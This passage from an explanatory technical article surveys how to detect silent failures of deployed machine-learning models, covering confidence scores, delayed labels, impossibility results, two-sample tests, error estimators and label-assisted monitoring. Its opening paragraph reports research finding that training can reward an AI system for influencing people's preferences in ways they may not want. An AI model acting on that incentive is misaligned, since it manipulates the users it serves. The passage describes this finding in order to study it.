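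*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change over time and an AI system's actions can influence them. In this model, training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Planning less far ahead, as the next-click system above does, only partly reduces this incentive. The paper also compares eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change. Each one either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the system so cautious that it avoids useful actions, and the paper concludes that there may be no straightforward solution.

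## Why neither the software nor the model reports an error

When a deployed model's answers get worse, a warning could come from checks in the surrounding software, the model's confidence scores, comparison with correct answers that arrive later, or the averages that staff watch. All of these can look normal while the failure continues. There is also a mathematical limit on what a monitor can detect from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

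### Checks on the form of a value

In the packing house, the software might check that each image has the right size, that every brightness value lies between 0 and 255, and that the model returns "sound" or "bruised" within a tenth of a second, but a black image passes all of these checks.

Programmers can test payroll software by calculating the correct pay from the hours worked and the hourly wage. They have no rule that gives the correct grade for every image of an apple, and if they did, they wouldn't need a trained model. The checks therefore cover only the form of a grade, not whether it is correct.

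Stricter limits cause false alarms and can still miss failed sensors. Suppose a factory has 100 thermometers, each read once a minute, and the software rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from that sensor's average. If normal readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them fall outside the limits, causing roughly 390 false alarms a day. The software still accepts readings from a failed thermometer whose default value is the average.

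A check for black images is easy to write and would catch the dead camera. But somebody has to think of each such fault beforehand, and this check would not catch a frozen image.

### Confidence comes from the same input

Most classifiers compute a score z for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of answer c = e^(z_c) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all answers k)

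The confidence score is usually the highest of the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. These probabilities always add up to 100%, so a model with only the answers "sound" and "bruised" must divide 100% between them even if the image is black.

When a model chooses between two answers, its confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 3 gives 95% and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. If a fault doubles the internal measurements from which the model computes its scores, the difference can double too, which raises the model's confidence on an input unlike any in its training data. Shin and Kim describe a related problem in a common image model that summarises each picture in 768 numbers before it chooses an answer. Because the confidence score is a single number, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions hardly affect it.

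Bungert and colleagues tested in 2023 whether better confidence scores could prevent silent failures in medicine. They compared nine scores, including the plain softmax confidence, on skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. They also created three kinds of shift:

- Corruption: they changed the brightness of the images, blurred or distorted them, or added noise.
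- Acquisition: they tested on images from a clinic, collection or laboratory batch that they had left out of training.
- Manifestation: they tested on variants of a disease that they had left out of training.

To calculate their measure, they drop cases one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence, and compute the error rate among the rest after each drop until no cases are left. The measure is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. The table gives it for the plain softmax confidence.

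| Images | No shift | Corruption | Acquisition | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Skin | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cells | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

None of the other scores beat the plain one consistently across all the tests. The best overall, which averaged the model's probabilities over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, lowered the chest X-ray figure only from 23.1% to 22.1%. On the unfamiliar skin lesions, the best of the nine scores still gave 45.5%. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores reliably prevents silent failures.

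The measure combines the classifier's errors with the flaws in its confidence scores. A classifier that is wrong half the time and has useless confidence scores would get about 50%, and so would one that is wrong 81% of the time and has perfect confidence scores. Either would serve a hospital badly, but researchers would need to improve the confidence scores of the first and the classifications of the second.

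Later work has improved confidence scores without solving the problem. Shin and Kim correct for the classifier's error rate and combine the softmax confidence with a measure of how far an image's internal features lie from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. The combined score matched or beat the softmax confidence in 382 of 385 pairings of model and shift. But for two versions of one model, it raised the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one by only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Shin and Kim used everyday photographs, so the gain on medical images is unknown. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still reports, in its review of earlier research, that elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than simple ones.

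### Correct answers that arrive late, selectively or never

Comparing predictions with the correct labels would show whether the model is failing, but labels often arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that banks learn which card payments were fraudulent when customers report them, days or weeks later. Insurance claims can take months or years, and some medical outcomes take years.

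Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and its accuracy suddenly falls from 95% to 85%. Labels arrive after 60 days, and an alarm goes off when accuracy over the latest 30 days of labelled cases drops below 92%. Measured accuracy stays at 95% for the first 60 days, then falls by a third of a percentage point a day and reaches 92% after nine more days. By then, the system has made about 69,000 more errors than it would have at its old accuracy.

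Other labels exist only for cases that the system selected. For example, a bank's investigators might check the 100 payments a day with the highest fraud scores, finding 80 frauds and missing another 20 among the unchecked payments. If criminals then invent a method that adds 100 low-scoring frauds a day, the investigators will still find 80 a day. Their records will show no change, but the share of fraud they catch will have fallen from 80% to 40%. Customers' complaints may later reveal the missed frauds.

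The packing house could have an extreme form of this problem if its staff cut open only rejected apples, to find out how much good fruit the plant throws away. Once the camera fails and the model grades every apple as sound, the staff have no apples to cut open, so the plant also stops getting new labels.

The clothes shop may never get the label, because its log covers only the items it displayed. Scarce labels probably help explain why only two sources in Naveed and colleagues' review monitored concept drift. Changes in inputs and predictions, which can be monitored without labels, received much more attention.

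### Averages over many devices and users

Even when labels are representative and arrive promptly, an average can hide a failure that affects few cases. Suppose a company has 200 cameras like the one in the packing house, each giving the right grade 98% of the time. One camera fails, and its accuracy falls to 90% because one apple in ten is bruised. The company's overall accuracy drops by 0.04 percentage points.

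If staff cut open ten apples per camera each day, they have 60,000 labels after a month. An average over that many apples typically varies by about 0.06 points by chance, so the drop is too small to notice. Splitting the same labels by camera makes the failure clear, because a working camera makes about 6 errors in 300 apples and the dead one makes about 30.

Splitting the data by camera creates more chances for false alarms, but here they would be rare. If the company investigates every camera with 15 or more errors in a month, it will almost certainly catch the dead one and will suspect a working one about once every four months. With fewer labels per camera, it would be much harder to limit both missed failures and false alarms.

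Bungert and colleagues found that averages hid large differences in their results. One confidence score did better than all the others on skin photographs from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital. On chest X-rays, switching off random parts of the network made the scores worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones. A hospital that chose a confidence score by its average result could therefore pick one that fails on its own scanners.

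An engineer can split camera data by serial number, but changes in taste rarely follow a category in the shop's database. If 5% of customers start to click half as often, an overall click rate of 10% falls to 9.75%, and the shop has no list of those customers.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a model predicts from a customer's record whether she would prefer wide or narrow trousers. It is right 90% of the time in world A and 60% of the time in world B, where tastes have changed. The customers' records have the same distribution in both worlds, and only P(y|x), the probability of a preference given a record, differs.

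A monitor computes some number T from the records and the model's outputs, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold t. The model is a fixed function, so its predictions and confidence scores depend only on the records. T therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and

P(T > t in world B) = P(T > t in world A)

The monitor's detection rate equals its false alarm rate. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of days in world A, it will also raise an alarm on 5% of days in world B. Changing the threshold changes both rates equally, and having more customers does not help.

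Looking inside the model does not help either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) develops a monitor that tracks how much each input contributes to the predictions. According to the thesis, this monitor cannot detect a pure concept shift, because such a shift does not change the model's behavior.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, extends the argument to worlds whose inputs differ slightly. Let δ be the total variation distance between the inputs in the two worlds, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event that depends only on the inputs. An alarm is such an event, so

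detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ δ

If δ is 0.1 and the false alarm rate is 5%, the monitor detects the failure at most 15% of the time. δ is measured over everything the monitor receives, such as a whole day's records, so it can grow as more data come in. If δ stays at zero however much data the monitor receives, the monitor never does better than chance.

Several experiments show this limit. Sanderink used a second model to predict the errors of an image classifier and averaged those predictions over 10,000 images. When the images were corrupted, this average separated good conditions from bad with an AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUC was 0.500, which is no better than chance.

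Solozobov tested monitors on 590,540 real online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In one test, he relabelled more and more of the frauds as legitimate but left the inputs unchanged. All the label-free signals were the same as without relabelling. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise reports exactly zero change in all its signals, in two fields of application.

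These zeros were certain in advance because the monitors never read the labels that the researchers changed. They confirm that the software works as designed, but they don't show how often real changes leave the inputs unaffected.

In another test, Solozobov added random noise to three of the payment data's input columns, and his signal for changed inputs fell at once from 0.95 to 0, the worst possible value. But the fraud model's performance hardly changed. In the first month, its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without. The model was already poor, so it had little accuracy to lose. Still, the monitor gave a strong warning about this nearly harmless change, although it gave none about the relabelling.

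Sanderink also studied a real change, in a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks connected with AI. In 2021 its rankings for the following 90 days were slightly worse than random, though market volatility, the usual warning sign, was unremarkable. Over the whole period from 2016 to 2025, average predicted error separated bad trading days from good ones with an AUC of only about 0.55. A monitor that relied mainly on how earlier rankings had turned out reached 0.72, though it had to wait 20 trading days for each result. These figures come from a simulation on past data, and that monitor did well partly because bad periods tend to last.

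### What the impossibility theorems leave open

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the limit. Suppose an engineer knows the full distribution of inputs and labels from training and the exact distribution of the new inputs. Without assumptions about the classifier, the engineer can determine its accuracy on the new data only if some other assumption leaves just one possible P(y|x) for that data. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

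The theorem also covers changes that a monitor can see. Suppose 10% of apples are bruised. A dark mark appears in the images of 90% of the bruised apples and 10% of the sound ones, and the model rejects every apple with a mark. It is then right 90% of the time, and 18% of images show a mark. One week, half of them do. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Why half of the images show a mark | Apples that are bruised | Model's accuracy |
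|---|---|---|
| Label shift: hail has bruised more apples | 50% | 90% |
| Covariate shift: more apples have marks, and half of those are bruised, as before | 26% | 74% |
| Sensor degradation: dirt on the lens adds marks at random | 10% | 59% |

The images have the same distribution in all three cases, so a monitor can detect that marks have become more common, but not whether the model has become worse.

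An assumption resolves the ambiguity. If the engineers assume covariate shift, they can reuse their old labelled images and give each one the weight

(how common such an image is now) / (how common it was in training)

Marked images get a weight of 0.50/0.18, or about 2.8, and unmarked ones 0.50/0.82, or about 0.6. In training, the errors were sound apples with marks (9% of all apples) and bruised apples without them (1%). The estimated error rate is therefore 9% × 2.8 + 1% × 0.6, or about 26%. This works only if every kind of new image also occurred in training, because missing kinds can't be reweighted. Under label shift, the engineers would first work out the new share of bruised apples from the share of marks, then weight the images by how common each label is.

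The estimate is reliable only if the covariate-shift assumption holds. If the real cause is dirt on the lens, the estimate is still 74%, and the images contain no evidence against it.

Other papers prove related limits. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which no amount of labelled training data and unlabelled new data is enough to choose between two ways of simplifying the inputs, because the two data sources differ only in their labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that return a set of possible answers, which must contain the true answer with a chosen probability for each class. It proves an impossibility result for guaranteeing this without new labels when both inputs and labels may shift. Mougan Navarro's thesis credits Chen and colleagues (2022) and Garg and colleagues with proofs that nobody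 can predict a model's degradation in general. It cites Fang and colleagues (2022), Zhang and colleagues (2021) and Guerin and colleagues (2022) for limits on detecting with certainty that an input lies outside the training distribution. Detecting such inputs is a different task from predicting degradation, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

The thesis also lists ways around the limit, such as knowing which variables cause which. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the labels and a few of the inputs shift, and proves that accuracy can then be determined. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also guarantees reliable detection only under certain assumptions. The next section covers these methods and others that collect a few labels.

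### Lost sensors and changed tastes

A pure preference change, like the one in world B, is subject to the two-worlds limit. Clicks and purchases partly overcome this limit because they are a kind of label, but only for the items on display. New purchases also eventually enter the customers' records, so the inputs start to shift. A monitor can then detect that something has changed, but not whether the rankings have become worse.

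The limit often doesn't prevent detection of a sensor blackout, because the blackout changes the inputs. When every image turns black, δ is close to 1, and even a monitor that tracks only average brightness would detect the failure with almost no false alarms.

Default values and frozen images are harder to detect because each input looks ordinary on its own. But Sanderink's limit applies in full only if the whole series of inputs has the same distribution in both worlds, and an hour of identical images is distributed differently from an hour of normal ones. A monitor can therefore detect the freeze by comparing each image with the last, but not by examining images one at a time.

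Some sensor faults leave the distribution of a model's inputs and outputs unchanged. Suppose an electrician accidentally swaps the cables of two cameras over neighbouring conveyor belts that carry the same kind of apple. Each model now receives sharp, varied images of real apples from the wrong belt. If one apple in ten is bruised on both belts and each model grades every image correctly, its grades are right for only 82% of the apples on its own belt. The images, grades and confidence scores on each belt have the same distribution as before the swap. Labels would reveal the mistake quickly, since about nine of every 50 apples cut open on either belt would have the wrong grade.

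## Detecting harmful change with few or no labels

Cutting open 50 apples on each belt would reveal the swapped cables, but many systems get their labels too late for such a check or never get them. A monitor without labels has to assume a link between what it can measure and the model's errors. The simplest monitors look for any change in the data. Others try to alert only on harmful shifts, which make the model's errors more frequent or more serious.

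### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares a recent sample with a reference sample, such as inputs held out from training. It calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The monitor alerts when the p-value falls below a limit, often 5%.

For a single number, such as a temperature, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(z) be the share of reference readings up to z, and G(z) the same share for recent readings. The test computes

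Z = the largest value of |F(z) − G(z)| over all z

In the factory with the broken thermometer, the software filled in the training average of 60 °C. Just below 60 °C, F is about 0.5 and G is 0, so Z is 0.5. With a large reference sample and ten recent readings, a Z of about 0.41 triggers an alert. Ten copies of the average therefore trigger one, even though each copy passes every range check.

This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. But a machine that has warmed up stays warm for a while, so ten consecutive readings from a working thermometer can also lie far from the usual pattern. Taking readings further apart reduces these false alarms but delays the alert.

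An image contains thousands of numbers, and there are several ways to compare so many at once:

- Test each of the K numbers separately, and alert only if the smallest p-value is below 5%/K. This Bonferroni correction keeps the false alarm rate at 5% or less.
- Compare the similarity of items within each sample with their similarity across the two samples. The maximum mean discrepancy does this for all the numbers together.
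- Train a domain classifier to distinguish recent inputs from reference inputs, and alert if it does better than chance on inputs held back from its training.

### The experiments in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests in *Failing Loudly*, first posted in 2018. They used images of handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10. They left the reference images unchanged and altered the test images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging the pictures, by removing images of one class, or by making tiny changes designed to mislead a classifier. They varied the strength of most changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the eligible images. They then ran each test on between 10 and 10,000 of the test images.

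The researchers also varied what the tests compared. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the versions detected.

| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one by one | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A classifier's probabilities for the ten classes | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's chosen class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
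| Output of a domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing a classifier's probabilities worked best overall. Lipton and colleagues (2018) had shown why this should work under label shift, and Rabanser's team found that it also worked for many other shifts.

One likely reason is the number of comparisons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to about 0.0016%. With the classifier's ten output probabilities, the threshold is 0.5%. The classifier has also learned to keep the features that distinguish the classes and discard much of the rest. Keeping only the predicted class discards too much, because an image whose top probability drops from 99% to 60% usually still gets the same prediction.

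This result lets engineers use a deployed classifier as its own shift detector. However, very different inputs can produce the same output probabilities, so a test of the outputs cannot detect a shift between them.

The averages in the table also depend on which shifts the researchers chose. With 100 images, the test of the classifier's probabilities detected the strongest noise 63% of the time and the weakest 3% of the time. With 10,000 images, it still detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect, with detection rates of 7% for 100 images and 70% for 10,000.

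### Significant but harmless shifts

More data make a two-sample test more sensitive, including to differences that don't matter. For two samples of n readings each, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test alerts at the 5% level when Z exceeds about

1.36 √(2/n)

This limit is 0.19 for 100 readings, 0.019 for 10,000 and 0.0019 for a million. Suppose a new lamp in the packing house makes the images brighter by a hundredth of a standard deviation, so that the true gap between F and G is about 0.004. With 10,000 images in each sample, the test would detect this change only slightly more often than it raises false alarms. With a million, it would almost always detect the change, though the apples' grades would hardly be affected. A small p-value is strong evidence that some difference exists, but it doesn't show that the difference is large or harmful.

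*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites Eck and colleagues (2022), who ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on deployed supply-chain models. Every test was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

Measuring the size of a shift instead of its significance avoids part of the problem. A common measure, the population stability index, divides the data into ranges and adds up

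(q − p) ln(q/p)

over the ranges, where p is a range's share of the reference data and q its share of the recent data. More data do not by themselves push this sum up. But a large shift can still be harmless, and a monitor that compares everything with one fixed reference may end up permanently on alert.

The same paper gives an example of this with 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club, a US lender. A credit model was trained on loans from 2008 and monitored on each later year's loans up to 2018. The index for the model's inputs was above 0.5 every year, more than twice the alert limit of 0.25. From 2012, all four of the monitor's signals exceeded their limits without any artificial changes to the data. Some of these alerts may have been justified, since the share of loans in default rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But the evaluation did not measure the credit model's accuracy,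 so it cannot show which ones were.

Rabanser and colleagues found clearer cases of harmless shift. In one, the new images showed objects from the opposite side to the reference images. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. The tests even detected a shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

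To tell harmful shifts from benign ones, the researchers proposed labelling a few of the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, the selected images are not typical, so the model's accuracy on them can be much lower than its overall accuracy. If a tenth of all images are blurred and the model gets half of those wrong, its accuracy on the selected images is 50%, but its overall accuracy has fallen by at most five percentage points.

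### Estimating the model's errors

A second model can learn to predict where the first makes mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) turns such an error estimator into a monitor. The monitor needs labelled data from before deployment, but none afterwards.

The estimator can be inaccurate about the size of each error as long as it usually gives higher values to cases with larger errors. After training it, the developers use labelled data to choose two thresholds, one for which true errors count as high and one for which estimates lead to a flag. Among the pairs that keep the share of wrong flags below a limit, such as 20%, they choose the one that catches the most high errors.

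Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled cases have a high error. The estimator flags 90 cases, 72 correctly and 18 wrongly. After deployment, it flags 200 of every 1,000 cases. If wrong flags are no more common than before, at most 18 of these 200 are wrong, so at least 182 cases have a high error, up from 100. The monitor should therefore raise an alert.

This inference assumes that flagged cases with low error do not become more common, on average over the time since deployment. A benign shift can violate this assumption by bringing in unfamiliar cases that the model handles well but the estimator flags. The assumption also protects only against false alarms. If the new errors occur in cases that the estimator does not flag, the share of flagged cases does not rise and the monitor gives no alert.

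The monitor also has to avoid false alarms over a long period. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day on independent data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Amoukou and colleagues build on a labelled method by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), which uses a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds, one for each moment, that are all correct together with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Staff can check the bounds after every case without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above 5%. (Test martingales, which the next section covers, also allow continuous checking.)

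The researchers used four datasets, on house prices, bicycle hire, home loans and health, to test how well the flags carry over to new data. They weakened each model by leaving out, for example, 80% of the training examples with an above-average value of one input. Then they gradually added such cases to the stream of new data. The estimators predicted the size of errors poorly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) below 0.3, but their flags caught 40–90% of the high errors in the new data. Wrong flags were almost always below 25% of all flags but sometimes reached 40%.

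These results support the idea that a rough estimator can be good enough. But the researchers removed examples only from the models' training data, so the estimators could presumably still learn about the models' weak spots from their own data. An estimator has no examples of a failure that begins after deployment, such as a loose camera cable.

### Disagreement among plausible models

Suppose the packing house trains two models only on smooth red apples. One might learn to detect brown patches and the other dents. Both would grade red apples correctly, but they would disagree about russet apples, which have naturally brown skin. The packing house could then tell that at least one model was wrong without cutting open an apple to check.

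D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, applies this idea without training many separate models:

1. Train: the developers give the network a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of one set of scores.
2. Calibrate: they take a batch of ordinary inputs and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from those scores. For each set, they calculate how often it differs from the model's usual answers, and record the highest rate. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
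3. Deploy: the monitor calculates the same highest rate for a batch of new inputs. It alerts if the result lies in the top 10% of the recorded rates.

After calibration, the monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data, which is useful in hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every device.

Each draw in step 2 samples an answer from the model's probabilities. If the model gives an answer 70% probability, about 30% of the draws differ from it. D3M's disagreement rate therefore largely reflects the model's average confidence, and a failure that leaves the model confident will hardly raise that rate.

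The paper's theory assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which excludes a pure preference change. Under that assumption, if the true rule is one of the plausible models, a rise in errors implies that at least this one disagrees with the deployed model more often than before. The proof of the reverse, that more disagreement implies more errors, has a gap. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least

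2(κ + ε)

where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs, and ε is a limit on the models' error rate. But disagreement between two fixed models is an event that depends only on the inputs, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ. No real shift can meet the condition, and the theorem therefore does not show that an alert means harm.

In experiments, D3M did about as well as Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and has to train more models during deployment. The table compares how often each detected a known harmful shift. It also includes the two-sample test of the classifier's probabilities that did best in *Failing Loudly*.

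| Shift | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Newly collected photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

With 200 cases, D3M detected all three shifts at least 99% of the time. Its results with few cases vary widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients. These results may also be too optimistic, because the researchers chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate and counted only runs in which the false alarm rate on ordinary data was below 10%. A hospital can check D3M's false alarm rate before deployment, but it can't tune the monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

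They also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals. The model used 900 inputs, such as laboratory results and diagnoses, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. In the first test, the researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it on half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M gave few alerts compared with the other methods. In the second, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and gradually increased the share of new patients who were over 85, a group in which 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the change. The evidence that D3M can ignore harmless change in hospital data therefore comes only from the first test.

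The researchers filled in missing values in these records with averages, so if a laboratory's results stopped arriving, the model would receive an average value for every patient. Plausible models might well agree about such patients, and D3M would then give no alert. The experiments did not cover this failure.

### Correcting many predicted labels with a few true ones

A few true labels remove the need to guess how inputs relate to errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that combines these true labels with many labels predicted by another model.

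At each step, the monitor receives some cases with true labels and more without. A labelling model predicts labels for all of them. The monitor then estimates the deployed model's current error rate as

R = T + η (U − S)

T is the error rate on the labelled cases, measured against the true labels. S and U are error rates measured against predicted labels, S on the same cases and U on the unlabelled cases. η is the weight given to the predicted labels.

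Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 12% of the labelled cases. It appears to be wrong on 7% of these cases and 6% of the unlabelled ones when judged by the predicted labels. The labelled sample therefore seems slightly harder than usual. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 6% − 7% = 11%.

If people choose the labelled cases at random, S and U have the same expected value, so the correction averages to zero however bad the labelling model is. Good predicted labels reduce the random variation in the estimate, but bad ones can increase it, so the monitor can adjust η from past data, lowering it when the predicted labels are of little use.

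The monitor alerts when

L > B + ε

where L is a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, B is an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, and ε is the rise that the operators will tolerate. L comes from a confidence sequence, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. Unlike the guarantee for the error estimator, this one requires no assumption about the kind of shift. It does require randomly chosen labels. If the packing house cuts open only rejected apples, the guarantee does not hold.

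Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that uses only the true labels. Both methods received one labelled case per step, and theirs also received 15 unlabelled cases. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which is far more than many operators would accept. In the first experiment, a classifier received increasingly noisy images. In the second, a small language model received harder questions from step 200.

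| Experiment | Average error rate passes the limit | Alert with predicted labels | Alert with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The predicted labels shortened the delay between the error rate passing the limit and the alert by about 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. A label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues (2025), which relies on assumptions similar to the error estimator's, did not alert during the image experiment.

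The monitor raises alerts earlier when the predicted labels are better. In the experiment with harder questions, the average alert came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The improvement is limited partly because the corrected estimate has a wider possible range. With η = 1, it can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, instead of between 0 and 1, and the monitor has to allow for this when it calculates L.

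Long healthy periods also delay an alert, because the monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment. If the error rate is 10% for 600 steps and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 150 steps to reach the 12% that operators tolerate in this example, even if every label is available. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration. Operators who need a quick alert would have to restart the average regularly or use another test.

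If the labelling model receives the same black images as the packing-house model, its labels are worthless too. The true labels still keep the estimate valid, but the predicted ones no longer speed up detection.

### How many labels a single check needs

Labelling a simple random sample of a few hundred cases can reveal a sizeable fall in accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy is known to be 90%, and its operators want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, with a 5% false alarm rate. They label n randomly chosen recent cases and raise an alarm if the measured accuracy is below a set limit.

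When the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy varies around it with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This is 0.3/√n at 90% and about 0.357/√n at 85%. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. For a 5% false alarm rate, the limit therefore has to be

0.90 − 1.645 × 0.3/√n

For an 80% chance of detection, 80% of the results at the lower accuracy must fall below the limit. This puts the limit 0.842 standard deviations above 85%, at

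0.85 + 0.842 × 0.357/√n

Setting the two expressions equal gives

√n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 ≈ 15.9

so n is about 252. The operators should raise an alarm if the measured accuracy is below 86.9%.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 252 |
| 88% | 1,471 |
| 89% | 5,728 |

The number of labels needed does not depend on how many cases the system handles. A service with ten million users needs about as many labels as one with ten thousand, if it chooses the cases at random. But if the failure affects only 5% of users, and their accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a random sample has to contain about 5,000 users to include 252 affected users.

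The calculation also assumes a single check and a known baseline accuracy. Repeating the check every week would cause between two and three false alarms a year. If the operators must also estimate the baseline accuracy, they need about 540 labels from each period.

Good predicted labels could reduce the number of true labels needed. Suppose a labelling model identifies 80% of the deployed model's errors and wrongly flags 2% of that model's correct answers. With an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases and η = 0.8, the check would need about 93 true labels instead of 252. This reduction is larger than those in Zhang's experiments, partly because a single check does not need the wider safety margins of continuous monitoring.

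### Which failures each method can detect

A two-sample test should detect a lost signal if the software keeps filling in the same value, because the repeated value changes the distribution. An error estimator or D3M may miss it, since a default value can look like an easy case. A two-sample test can detect a plausible but wrong reading only if the offset is large enough for the sample size. Rabanser's rotated and moved pictures provide some evidence on this, because a camera that turns in its mount has a similar effect.

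The experimental evidence for these methods is strongest for failures caused by new inputs. A two-sample test also raises alerts when the new inputs are harmless, while the error estimator and D3M depend on how the new inputs resemble the old ones.

If user preferences change but the inputs do not, all three label-free methods raise alarms no more often than if nothing had changed, by the two-worlds argument in the previous section. True labels can reveal the change if they record what users want now, for example through a survey of randomly chosen customers. Zhang and colleagues mention changing user preferences as a reason for monitoring, but their experiments do not include such a change. True labels can also reveal sensor failures if people obtain the labels without relying on the faulty sensor.

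In the table, an asterisk marks an entry that follows from the method's assumptions alone, without an experiment on that failure.

| Method | Lost signal, filled with a default value | Plausible wrong reading | New inputs | Preference change, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | detects repeated values* | detects offsets that are large for the sample size | detects harmful and harmless ones | cannot detect |
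| Error estimator | detects only if the default resembles past errors* | detects only if the reading resembles past errors* | detects if they resemble past errors | cannot detect |
| D3M | detects only if plausible models disagree about the default* | detects only if plausible models disagree about the reading* | detects if plausible models disagree | cannot detect* |
| Random true labels, with or without predicted ones | detects if errors rise enough* | detects if errors rise enough* | detects if errors rise enough | detects if the labels reflect the new preference* |

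## Separating sensor faults from other changes by monitoring several points

An alert from a label-free monitor shows that the data have changed, but not whether someone should replace a sensor, retrain the model or leave both alone. Engineers can narrow down the cause by monitoring several points between the sensor and the final output and checking which monitors raise an alert.

### A running bet on what is new

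Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a monitor that suits this approach. It works as a guessing game:

1. The software pairs each new input with a randomly chosen old one that it has kept aside.
2. It shuffles the two, and a small neural network guesses which is newer.
3. It raises or lowers a running score, depending on whether the guess was right.
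4. It adds the new input to the network's training examples, so that the network can learn to recognise a change that began after deployment.

If nothing has changed, both inputs come from the same distribution, and any network will be right half the time on average. The score behaves like a gambler's money. It starts at 1, and after n guesses, of which S_n were right, it is

M_n = e^(S_n) / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

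A right guess multiplies the score by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These two factors average 1, so if the data haven't changed, the expected score after the next guess equals the current score. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A test martingale is a martingale used as evidence against a hypothesis, in this case that the data haven't changed.

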